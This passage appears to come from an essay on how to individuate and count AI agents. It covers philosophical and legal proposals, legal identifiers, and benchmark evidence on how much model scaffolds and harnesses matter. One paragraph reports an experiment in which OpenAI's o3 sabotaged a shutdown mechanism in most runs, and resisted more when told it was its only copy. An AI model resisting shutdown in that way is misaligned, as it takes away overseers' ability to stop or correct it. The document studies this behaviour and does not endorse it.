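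Kenton's test requires changing what the system's actions lead to. Suppose somebody alters the editing tool so that it writes to a copy of the login file instead of the original. The software test will then keep failing after the edit. The model's weights don't change, and the same input still produces the same range of outputs, so the model seems no more adaptive than the thermostat. But the failure enters the running record, and the instance may then look for the original file and change it another way. Someone could call this a new policy for the task, or the old policy with a new input. On the second, stricter description, only a system that includes the training process adapts, because only training changes the weights.

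Including the developer exposes a known fault in the procedure. Kenton and colleagues show that it merges a human and a robot into one agent when they share a goal, which violates one of its assumptions. The developer and the coding agent both aim for a passing test, so the procedure would merge them too. One shared goal is enough to connect them, even if the developer also cared about keeping intruders out and the coding agent didn't.

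## Ways of counting AI agents

Under Kenton and colleagues' procedure, an actor-critic system contains one agent or two, depending on how detailed the description of the system is. Agents built on language models are also hard to count in everyday use, because people can copy them, replace their models halfway through a task and run hundreds at once. Philosophers call this the problem of individuation. It arises at a single moment (are two instances running side by side one agent or two?) and over time (is this the same agent that was running yesterday?).

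We rarely ask how to count people, because each person has one body, one memory and one set of plans, and these stay together from day to day. An AI agent's weights, record of past events, manner and goal can be separated from one another, so an observer has to decide which of them to count by.

### Seven candidate units

Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, lists six ways to draw the boundary of an AI self: weights, instance, collective, lineage, character, and scaffolded or situated system. The list comes from *The Artificial Self* (2026), by Raymond Douglas, Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who tested whether models can adopt these boundaries and whether doing so changes their behaviour. Loi points out that a model adopting a boundary doesn't show that the boundary is correct.

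The philosopher David Chalmers adds a seventh candidate, the conversation. The table gives a plain interpretation of each candidate. In it, "lineage" means the successive versions of a model, "collective" means all the instances running at one time, and "character" means a recognisable way of behaving.

| Unit | Copying the weights to another server | Replacing the weights with a retrained version | Changing the instructions | Starting a sub-agent |
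|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Still one agent, now in two places | A new agent | The same agent | The same agent, unless the sub-agent uses another model |
| Instance | No change until somebody starts a run | A new agent, since an instance runs one model | The same agent with a different context | A second agent |
| Conversation | No change | The same agent, if the conversation continues | The same agent | Probably a second agent, since it has its own context |
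| Character | The same agent, wherever it appears | The same agent, if its manner survives | Possibly a new agent | The same agent, if it behaves alike |
| Scaffolded system | No change until somebody puts a scaffold around the copy | The same agent with a new part, or a new agent | The same agent, slightly altered | The same agent with one more part |
| Lineage | The same agent | The same agent, one version later | The same agent | The same agent, if the sub-agent's model is in the family |
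| Collective | A larger agent, once the copy is in use | Unclear, since the old members stop and new ones start | The same agent, with one member behaving differently | The same agent with one more member |

Each way of counting agents has an awkward consequence. If the agent is the weights, then one agent is working against itself when one person asks a model to break into a website and another asks the same model to defend it. If the agent is the instance, a provider that updates its model overnight ends many agents without any of their users noticing.

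### Conversations and the hardware that runs them

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users interact with "quasi-agents", which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix leaves open whether these are beliefs and desires in the full sense. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list five things Chalmers looks for in whatever a user is talking to. It should really process the inputs and produce the outputs, last through the conversation, appear to have fairly coherent beliefs and desires, actually have those beliefs and desires, and be a single unified system.

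Chalmers rejects the model as the agent a user talks to, because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. He also rejects the hardware, because successive messages may go to different servers and a single chip handles several people's conversations in parallel. The "virtual instance", the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware, is a more promising candidate. But some products switch between a standard model and a reasoning model partway through a conversation, and their users would then be talking to two agents in turn. Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a series of virtual instances that successively carry on the same conversation.

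The case for threads over virtual instances depends largely on the requirement that the agent last through the conversation. Someone willing to accept two agents in one conversation would have little reason to prefer threads.

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, rejects all of these candidates. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation with the next, and that this is too little to make a lasting individual. He calls the appearance of one a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connections are much richer than a transcript. As a model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it stores sets of numbers that later steps use. When the model Llama 3 70B predicts the 101st token, it has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such connections to the previous 100 tokens, and each carries 128 numbers. They think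 this supports the virtual instance over the thread, even when the model changes during a conversation.

The size of these figures isn't decisive, because the same weights can recompute the stored numbers from the transcript. A provider could delete the numbers after every message and the conversation would go on much as before. Birch could say that the stored numbers add nothing to the transcript and the weights. But a person's memories would still be theirs even if somebody could rebuild them from a diary.

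### Characters that move between conversations

Some researchers look inside the model's activity for a unit to count, such as a persona. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can push it into a broadly "evil" persona that also appears in unrelated conversations. Beckmann and Butlin consider two ways of counting by persona. One counts each stretch of a conversation in which a single persona is active as one agent. The other groups all the stretches in which one model has the same persona into one agent, even across conversations. Both require personas to be fairly distinct and stable inside the model, and the evidence for this is preliminary.

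Loi starts with users who read an unfamiliar reply and think "this is so Claude" without knowing which model or process produced it. He argues that a character is separable from its bearer. A new conversation can show the familiar character at once, without any record of earlier ones, and a long conversation can drift into a different character without ending. A human parodist can write in the same manner too, much as a guitarist can play a solo in the style of David Gilmour. Loi doesn't claim to have shown that people recognise this character reliably, but he describes the blind tests needed to show it.

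Many things can share a character, so we can't count agents by counting characters. Character may still matter a great deal to users. When OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o, users objected to losing its warmth and conversational style, and the company restored access for a time. Those users probably weren't worried about whether the same virtual instance would continue.

### Thin and thick identity

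Lawyers also need to count AI agents, because a court has to direct a penalty at something. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in 2030 in which a person lets an AI agent speed up their home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and works with a group of small, cheap agents that examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and the log shows that a version of the main agent approved the plan, but nobody admits to running that version.

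Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into two parts. The first, thin identity, ties each action of an AI to a human principal, much as banks have to know who their customers are. This requires telling AIs apart well enough not to blame one person for what another person's agent did. That is difficult partly because people who risk being sued will prefer agents that nobody can trace, and because starting a new instance is far easier than stealing a human identity.

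Thick identity sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that legal penalties can change what an AI does. Arbel and colleagues explain it with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's offences, or transfer her property to Betty before a court can seize it. In that case, the law should treat the twins as one agent and punish both.

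On this account, the number of agents depends on how their goals are related, not on the number of bodies or copies. When goals partly overlap, no whole number seems right. Suppose Betty cares half as much about her twin Anna's losses as about her own, and could gain $10,000 from an offence. Fining Anna $15,000 would feel to Betty like losing $7,500, which wouldn't deter her. A $25,000 fine would feel like losing $12,500, which would be enough to deter her. A court could therefore deter Betty without deciding whether the twins were one agent or two, but it would need to know how much she cared about Anna's losses.

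Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why it is hard to isolate an AI agent in this sense:

- An agent can start many copies of itself, and it is hard to tell which of them share beliefs and desires.
- Models from different companies can work together so closely that they resemble one agent.
- People can replace an agent's weights, instructions and context one after another, like the planks of the ship of Theseus, and there is no clear point at which the old agent ends.
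- Some instances last only for one small job, while others may run for years.
- Anyone who copies an agent can copy the weights alone, the weights and instructions, or the whole history, and two full copies have an equal claim to be the original.
- Nobody can yet read an agent's goals from its weights, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

An experiment on shutdown gives a little evidence about whether a model's goals might extend to its copies. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, found that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. But the prompt combined two claims,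 and the threat of never running again could have had the same effect on a model indifferent to its copies.

### Whether the human principal is enough

Many legal scholars would stop at thin identity. Arbel and colleagues report that Jack Balkin agrees with Ryan Calo that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among people when AI systems cause benefits or injuries. Maarten Herbosch argues that today's agents are too limited, and consult people too often, for legal personhood to have much appeal. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl think that existing technical and commercial arrangements restrain agents considerably, and that responsibility should stay with people and the firms that deploy the agents.

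Arbel and colleagues reply to Herbosch that agents now work for longer without help. Their main reply compares agents to employees. If a Wal-Mart employee murders people, the law can punish the employee as well as the company. It would be strange if the law could punish only the company, whose managers can't read minds or watch everybody all the time. People who use AI agents are in a similar position to those managers, because they delegate tasks to avoid making every decision themselves.

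The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company has far more power over software than over its staff. It can quickly retrain an AI's character or block every action outside a list, which it can't do with an employee. Making developers and users pay for harm gives them a reason to use these powers, and a court can hold them liable without knowing how many AIs were involved. The argument for thick identity is stronger when the responsible person is dead, bankrupt or abroad, or couldn't reasonably have prevented the harm. Even then, penalising the AI prevents further harm only if the AI responds to penalties, but the victims could still be paid if it owned money.

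### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose to create a countable unit by law. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a company that humans own and AIs run. Like other companies, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would work as follows:

1. A human registers the A-corp and discloses who owns it.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key, and a public registry holds a matching key that anyone can use to check the A-corp's signature.
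3. The manager issues limited permissions to other AIs. One instance might be allowed to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100.
4. A bank or seller checks the signature and the permission before dealing with any of them. It doesn't need to know whether two instances are the same agent.
5. Every action carrying a valid signature legally belongs to the A-corp, which can't escape liability by blaming a sub-agent.

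This would provide thin identity fairly directly, since anyone harmed could trace a signed action to the A-corp and then to its owners. Like shareholders, the owners would normally risk only what they had invested, though courts could make them pay more in cases such as fraud or inadequate funding. The scheme works only if agents use their keys. Arbel and colleagues expect the law would eventually have to require this, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, and criminals may prefer not to check.

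The route to thick identity is less direct. Every AI needs resources, particularly computing power, to reach its goals, and an A-corp that breaks the law could lose those resources. Its manager therefore has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Suppose the manager is booking a flight to Istanbul, and another instance of the same model, which is booking one to Copenhagen, asks for access. The manager might let it compare the prices of cars to the airport but not buy tickets. A-corps whose managers choose badly waste money on conflicting projects and go bankrupt, so most of the survivors should have coherent goals.

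The first half of this argument assumes part of what it is meant to show. The Istanbul instance already has a definite goal, knows what that goal is, and protects the A-corp's money to achieve it. An instance whose goals changed with each new prompt would have no consistent reason to protect anything, and one that existed only until the ticket was booked might not respond to a fine three months later. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as expected payoffs change. This supports the claim that models respond to incentives in a given situation, but not that groups of them would organise themselves into lasting agents.

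Selection through bankruptcy assumes less, because it could work even if no AI knew its own goals. But it removes only A-corps that run out of money, so a profitable one could survive for years with muddled goals, as many ordinary companies do. An owner could also keep a failing one alive by adding money. Or the owner could take all the profits, leaving the AIs little reason to earn them. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let AIs spend some of the money on their own goals as a kind of salary.

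Limited liability weakens the incentives further. Suppose an A-corp has $10,000 and can take an action that earns $5,000 but has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage. It ends up with $15,000 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, an average of $13,500. The A-corp therefore gains $3,500 on average from an action whose expected damage is $100,000. Ordinary companies have the same problem, and Arbel and colleagues are willing to make owners liable for more if experience shows this is necessary.

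Registration would not solve the problem of Anna and Betty either. If instances with the same goals ran two A-corps, one could break the law while the other kept the assets, and fining the first might deter neither. The registry would show whether the two had the same owner, but not whether their managers had the same goals. A court could certainly count an A-corp as a unit, but whether it was also one agent would depend on the goals of the AIs inside it, which is what made counting difficult before registration.

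### What receives an identifier

A more modest proposal is to give each AI an identifier. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which distinguishes one Boeing 747 from all the others and can be used to look up its repair history. They assign identifiers to instances, each defined by a context window and the user who started it. They do this because an instance that has malfunctioned or been hijacked may behave badly while other instances of the same system work normally. Each identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance, and comes with further information, such as past incidents.

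Chan and colleagues also give rules for several of the cases that trouble philosophers:

- If a user reloads a saved conversation, it keeps its identifier.
- If a user regenerates a reply and continues both versions, each version gets its own identifier, with a link to their common ancestor.
- If somebody combines several instances into a new one, it gets a new identifier with links to its parts, which can go on running separately.
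- If somebody retrains a system, the new version gets a new system identifier with a link to the old one.

The links matter more than the exact definition of an instance. Suppose an agent starts several sub-agents with different companies to make scam calls. Each has its own identifier, but the police can follow the links from any of the calls to the first agent and its user without deciding how many agents there were. Chan and colleagues note that, with such links, some other definitions of an instance would work just as well.

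The scheme would have gaps. A user could paste an old conversation into a new one by hand, so no link between them would appear, and people who run models on their own machines might not use identifiers at all. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that criminals could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. It compares agent identifiers to the process numbers in an operating system, which allow one running program to be monitored or restricted without stopping the rest.

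Existing tools mostly identify something other than an individual agent. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the access tokens and keys that programs use to reach online services could help trace an incident, but an internet address may not reliably identify an agent instance. Chan and colleagues point out that access tokens usually identify only a user or a device, and don't follow an agent between services. In an A-corp, the company would have the main identity, and its manager could issue separate tokens to individual instances.

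### Counting the agents in the login repair

The login repair involved a first instance, a sub-agent that searched the project, one scaffold and one developer. The schemes count them differently.

| Scheme | Number of agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One or two | The sub-agent may run on a cheaper model |
| Hardware | Unknown | Any number of servers may have handled the requests |
| Virtual instance | Two | Each instance has its own context |
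| Thread | Probably two | Only a summary of the search enters the first instance's conversation |
| Character | One, if both behave alike | The sub-agent's instructions may give it a different manner |
| Scaffolded system | One | The sub-agent is a part of the system |
| Lineage | One, if both models belong to one family | The same agent is also working for everyone else who uses that family |
| Collective | Part of one, or of two if the models differ | Other users' instances belong to it too |
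| Identifiers of Chan and colleagues | Two, with a link between them | One instance started the other |
| Thin identity | No count needed | Both instances trace back to the developer, or to the developer's employer |
| Thick identity | Probably one | The sub-agent's goal comes from the first instance |
| A-corp | None today, or one if both acted under the same company | Nobody has registered an A-corp |

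The counts also change over time. Suppose the developer closes the session in the evening, the provider replaces the model overnight, and the developer reopens the session in the morning. The agent is new if we count by weights or virtual instances, but the same if we count by threads. The rules of Chan and colleagues would keep the instance part of the reloaded session's identifier and change the system part.

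The differences would matter if the evening's edit had switched off the login check. The provider would have to test the old weights to find out whether the model is likely to repeat the mistake for other users, because the new weights may behave differently. It would need the session record, which was kept when the model changed, to find out what led to this particular edit. A customer seeking compensation would need the name of a person or company, whether one agent or two worked on the login code.

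## Experiments that keep the model and change the rest of the system

A coding agent's repairs may get better or worse when its provider replaces the model, or when the provider keeps the model and rewrites the scaffold. Researchers have tested both kinds of change on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Their results help show how much of an ability comes from the model and how much from the system around it.

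### One model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. A player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on whether the player finishes the game and on how few actions it needs compared with human testers. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives two headline scores for the model from September 2026: 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

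The two harnesses differ in what they carry forward from earlier moves. The Standard harness carries forward the visible notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and it condenses the earlier parts of long conversations, which is called compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

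| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline scores come from different levels of effort, so the fairest comparison is probably 62.7 with 98.6. Reasoning effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness and hardly any with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores near 100 can't rise much further. But Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter still scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness, and the Provider Adapter run cost slightly less.

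ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its own company's features for managing context. It now publishes both results with labels.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had complained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games while producing about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed a large effect in the same direction.

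Both of Astra's scores depend on the harness as well as the model. Even the Standard harness presents the game as text, carries the notes and turns the model's output into moves, and Astra couldn't play without it.

The Provider Adapter mostly adds the model's own earlier reasoning, not somebody else's knowledge of the games. Someone who identifies the agent with an instance and its record could therefore say that the Standard harness removes part of the agent's memory, and that only the higher score measures the whole agent. The scores are also compatible with identifying the agent with the weights and calling the saved reasoning an aid, like a notebook in an exam.

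OpenAI reported a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra when it launched the model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from a different harness, called Standard. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, so 37.2 points of the apparent 92.1-point improvement came from giving Astra a different harness and a different reasoning setting.

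### Why a score can't always be divided

Crediting the harness with 37 points and the new model with 55 assumes that the harness would have added the same amount to any model. An invented example shows how this assumption can mislead.

| | Plain scaffold | Rich scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 30 |
| Newer model | 30 | 80 |

Suppose a company replaces the older model and the plain scaffold with the newer model and the rich scaffold, and the system's score rises from 20 to 80. If the company changes the model first, the new model adds 10 points and the new scaffold adds 50. If it changes the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 10 and the model adds 50. Both accounts are correct, so neither part has a fixed share of the 60-point gain.

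Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other has been made. Its size here is 80 − 30 − 30 + 20 = 40 points, which appear only when the newer model and the rich scaffold are used together. Averaging each part's gain over the two orders in which the changes can be made credits each part with 30 points. That is a reasonable way to split a bonus between two engineering teams, but it doesn't show that either part produced 30 points by itself.

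If the newer model scored 40 with the rich scaffold instead of 80, there would be no interaction, and each change would add 10 points, whichever came first. We could then divide the improvement between the model and the scaffold, but not the whole score, because the first 20 points also needed both a model and a scaffold.

### Models crossed with scaffolds

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They also varied the scaffold, although only some of the benchmarks had more than one. On a test of using websites, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

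They also compared scaffolds built for one benchmark with a general-purpose scaffold. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific results and in 11 of 12 on software repair. The general one was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

The effects of model and scaffold are sometimes additive. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) takes four scores from this leaderboard's software repair test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68 to 34 per cent when the general scaffold replaced the specialised one, and GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12. Each lost 34 points, so Claude's lead stayed at 22 points. But Claude lost half of its score and GPT-5 lost about three quarters, so model and scaffold show no interaction only if we measure the losses in points rather than proportions.

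The leaderboard's page for *CORE-Bench Hard*, the test of reproducing scientific results, shows the opposite case. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8 per cent with a scaffold that uses Claude Code. The page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* gives its earlier score with the specialised CORE-Agent scaffold as 42.2 per cent. The older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2 per cent with Claude Code and 51.1 per cent with another scaffold. Changing to Claude Code thus seems to have helped the newer model a great deal but not the older one.

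Each score comes from a single run. Almost all the scores are multiples of one forty-fifth, which suggests 45 tasks. If so, Opus 4.1 dropped by only four tasks, which could easily be chance, whereas Opus 4.5 gained sixteen. Checking the answers by hand also raised the 77.8 per cent score to 95.5. About a week after publishing the lower results, the same team announced that the benchmark was finished, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

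A scaffold can even contain some of the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that one scaffold for a customer-service benchmark included examples from the benchmark in its prompt, so they removed that scaffold from their analysis. The problem was not apparent from the scores, and they discovered it by examining the logs after they had paid for the runs.

### Rewriting the scaffold, then retraining the model

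*SIA* changes both the model and the scaffold. Hebbar and colleagues began with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, in a simple scaffold. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrote the scaffold repeatedly until the scores stopped improving, and the system then retrained gpt-oss-120b. They used three tasks: choosing the right charge for a Chinese criminal case from 191 possibilities, writing a fast program for a graphics chip, and removing noise from data on gene activity. Higher scores are better on all three.

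| Task | First scaffold | Best scaffold, same weights | Retrained weights too | Share of the gain that came before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 64% |
| Graphics chip | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1% |
| Gene data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 80% |

The shares in the last column, calculated from the scores, range from almost nothing to four fifths. They hold only for this order of changes. Hebbar and colleagues didn't test the retrained weights with the first scaffold, so each two-by-two table has an empty cell, and we can't tell how much the weights and scaffold interact.

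It is also hard to say whose ability the scaffold's share represents. For the criminal charges, Claude wrote the revisions, and the rewritten system relied on a conventional statistical classifier, which contains no language model. The 70.1 per cent may also be too optimistic, because Hebbar and colleagues describe scoring the model's programs on the test cases during retraining.

They conclude that retraining gives the model knowledge that changes to the scaffold can't supply. Their gene-data result doesn't quite support this. The improvement after retraining came from two lines of code that rounded the values to whole numbers and removed negative ones. Any programmer could have put those lines in the scaffold, so the experiment shows only that the automatic search for better scaffolds missed them. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes between making a model more capable and making its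 task easier, and here either could have produced the same improvement.

### One agent or a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the members work separately and a program combines their outputs. Centralised teams have a coordinator, decentralised teams discuss the task among themselves, and hybrid teams combine the two. The study covered 260 combinations of nine models, six benchmarks and these five structures. Kim and colleagues kept the prompts and tools the same and matched the total computing budget, so each member of a team could use less computation than an agent working alone. They counted one loop controlled by one model instance as one agent, however many tools it had.

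On financial analysis, centralised teams averaged 63.1 per cent and single agents 34.9 per cent, a relative improvement of about 81 per cent. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Single agents averaged 56.8 per cent and independent teams 17.0 per cent, a relative fall of 70 per cent.

The records of individual runs suggest why. To make a stone wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one member look up the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third craft the wall. In the financial task, by contrast, members could usefully search different sources at the same time.

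Teams also tended to help less once a single agent could already solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. Errors spread more in independent teams, for which Kim and colleagues estimate an "error amplification" of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures measure the extra work caused by failures of coordination, rather than the rate of failed tasks, which was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents.

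The general pattern is less certain than the individual results. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains about 37 per cent of the variation in scores, and two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination. The statistical model was better at predicting which structure would work best, and was right for 87 per cent of the combinations held back to test it.

Kim and colleagues also cite a study by Mert Cemri and others, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which identified 14 kinds of failure. Some team failures are hard to blame on any one member. Kim and colleagues point out that members have to compress what they know into messages, and that their understanding of the situation diverges as each of them acts. In the login repair, the sub-agent might correctly report where the project uses the faulty function, and the first instance might then rely on that report after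 another edit had made it out of date. Each step would be reasonable given what was known, but the repair would still fail. Such failures are a good reason to examine the whole system when something goes wrong, but they don't show that the team is an agent, because they also happen between people who don't form one, as when two people miss each other at a station.

### Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve

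If the best models performed equally well in any scaffold, it would be easier to attribute the ability to the models themselves. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* provides some evidence of this in its collection of published scores on a software repair benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent depending on the scaffold, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6 per cent. But the later range covers three scaffolds and mixes two models, and the scores don't come from a controlled comparison.

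*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the minimal mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a full commercial-style scaffold, in a controlled experiment with ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. On a sample of 300 software repairs, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. It was only 0.6 points with the strongest DeepSeek model, but larger with the mid-range models in that family.

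When the agents had to build a whole program from scratch, though, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. The strongest Qwen model scored 51.7 with it and 42.9 with the minimal scaffold. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically on software repair, since it has had so much attention. In that case, the narrowing gap would mean that training had taught the models to do some of the work the scaffold used to do.

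Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the question more directly. He registered a prediction in advance that the strongest models would depend less on their scaffolds, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. At the harder level, after he excluded runs affected by a software fault, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22 for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. The difference between these two models was the reverse of what he had predicted, but GPT-5.5, also among the strongest, had a gap of only 6 points.

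Starace's results have weaknesses. Counting the faulty runs as wrong answers reduces the gap for Opus to 14 points. The simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, so part of the difference may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organises the work. He also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences. Changing the scaffold altered a given model's success rate by 0 to 8 points, and most of these differences could have been due to chance. However, the amount of text the model processed per solved task varied up to fortyfold, so two scaffolds with the same success rate could cost a company very different amounts to run.

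Scaffolds seem to matter less on familiar, narrow tasks, but they can still matter a great deal on new or open-ended ones. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 fit this pattern. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that scaffolds stop mattering.

No component has a fixed value, either. Hu and colleagues found that sub-agents with task-specific jobs raised the strongest Qwen model's score by 5.9 points, while sub-agents with general roles lowered it. File tools added 4.6 points. Adding all the components together raised the score by 7.4 points, less than the sum of the gains from the two that helped. Compressing the context lowered the score by 4.9 points, apparently because it removed details that the model needed later. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, however, context compaction was one of two changes that together raised scores sharply.

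### What performance shows about agency

All these experiments measure performance, which is different from agency. The best violin for one player may be the wrong one for another, but nobody infers from this interaction that the violin is part of the violinist. Similarly, interactions between models and scaffolds show that we can't always credit a score to one part, but they don't show that the whole system is an agent.

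Changing the model and keeping the scaffold wouldn't locate agency either. One scaffold in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* scored 49.0 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2 per cent with Opus 4. That difference shows that the model affects the system's performance, but it doesn't show whether the agent is the model or the whole system.

The model also never works alone in an experiment. Even a one-question test needs software to send the question and something to read the answer. Testing a model in many scaffolds can show how portable its abilities are, which is useful evidence for someone who thinks the model is the agent. But a model that did equally well in every scaffold tested would still have needed a scaffold each time.

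ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing agency than most benchmarks, because players have to work out the goal and change their behaviour as they learn what their actions do. Miehling and colleagues made this kind of adaptation one of their conditions for functional agency. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to reinterpret the game at every move when it had no access to its earlier reasoning, and that it learned much better with the reasoning restored. This suggests that a harness can affect how agentic a system is, as well as how often it gets the right answer, but it does not settle where the agent ends.

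### Reporting the whole configuration

Evaluators have to decide whether they are testing a model or a product. For assessing a model, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends running it in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. A test of a product should include the product's own scaffold. Two scaffolds may have similar overall scores while solving different tasks, so an average can hide the difference between them.

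A useful report would therefore name the exact model and its reasoning setting, the version of the scaffold, the prompts and the tools. It would describe what the system keeps from earlier steps and how it shortens a long record. It would also give the limits on time and cost, the number of runs and the method of grading. In the results above, several of these made a large difference on their own.

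The same applies to tests of conduct. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed a bank's rules in 156 cases, using five harnesses. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6 per cent of the cases correctly (about 10 mistakes) in a harness with a reviewer, but 82.1 per cent (about 28 mistakes) when it could reach the bank's policy only by searching for it. Another model's results hardly changed between harnesses, though the evidence that the models differ in this way is only suggestive. A bank that tested qwen3.8-flash-next with the reviewer and then deployed it with the search tool could expect nearly three times as many mistakes as in its test.

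## What surveys and usage logs of deployed agents count

To learn which agents people use and how closely they supervise them, researchers catalogue products, analyse usage logs or send out questionnaires. Benchmarks don't provide this information, since they show how one configuration performed on a fixed set of tasks. For each method, researchers have to choose a unit to count, such as a product, a tool call or a company, and hardly any of the published figures are counts of individual agents.

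### Turning a matter of degree into a list

The first edition of *The AI Agent Index*, published in February 2025, lists 67 systems. Each named system has one entry, regardless of its release or the model inside it. The index excludes any system without "a meaningfully higher degree of agency" than ChatGPT-4o, which could search the web and let users customise its instructions. It also excludes language models, most development frameworks and systems that did only a narrow job. It makes a few exceptions for products that leading companies had announced but not yet released, including OpenAI's o3, even though o3 is a language model.

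Fifty of the 67 systems specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer. The compilers found public documentation for 47, but a public safety policy for only 13 and public results of outside safety tests for only 6.

For the next edition, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, began with 95 candidates and kept 30. They turned four scales of agenticness into pass marks, and a product had to pass all four:

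- For autonomy, it had to reach at least level 2 on Feng's scale, where user and agent plan and work together.
- For goal complexity, it had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own, starting from a general description of the task.
- For interaction with its environment, it had to be able to choose its tools and change things on a computer.
- For generality, it had to cope with vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

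The coding agent in the login repair passes the second test, since its first instance alone made six tool calls. The minimum of three is somewhat arbitrary, but a catalogue needs a threshold because each product has to be either included or left out.

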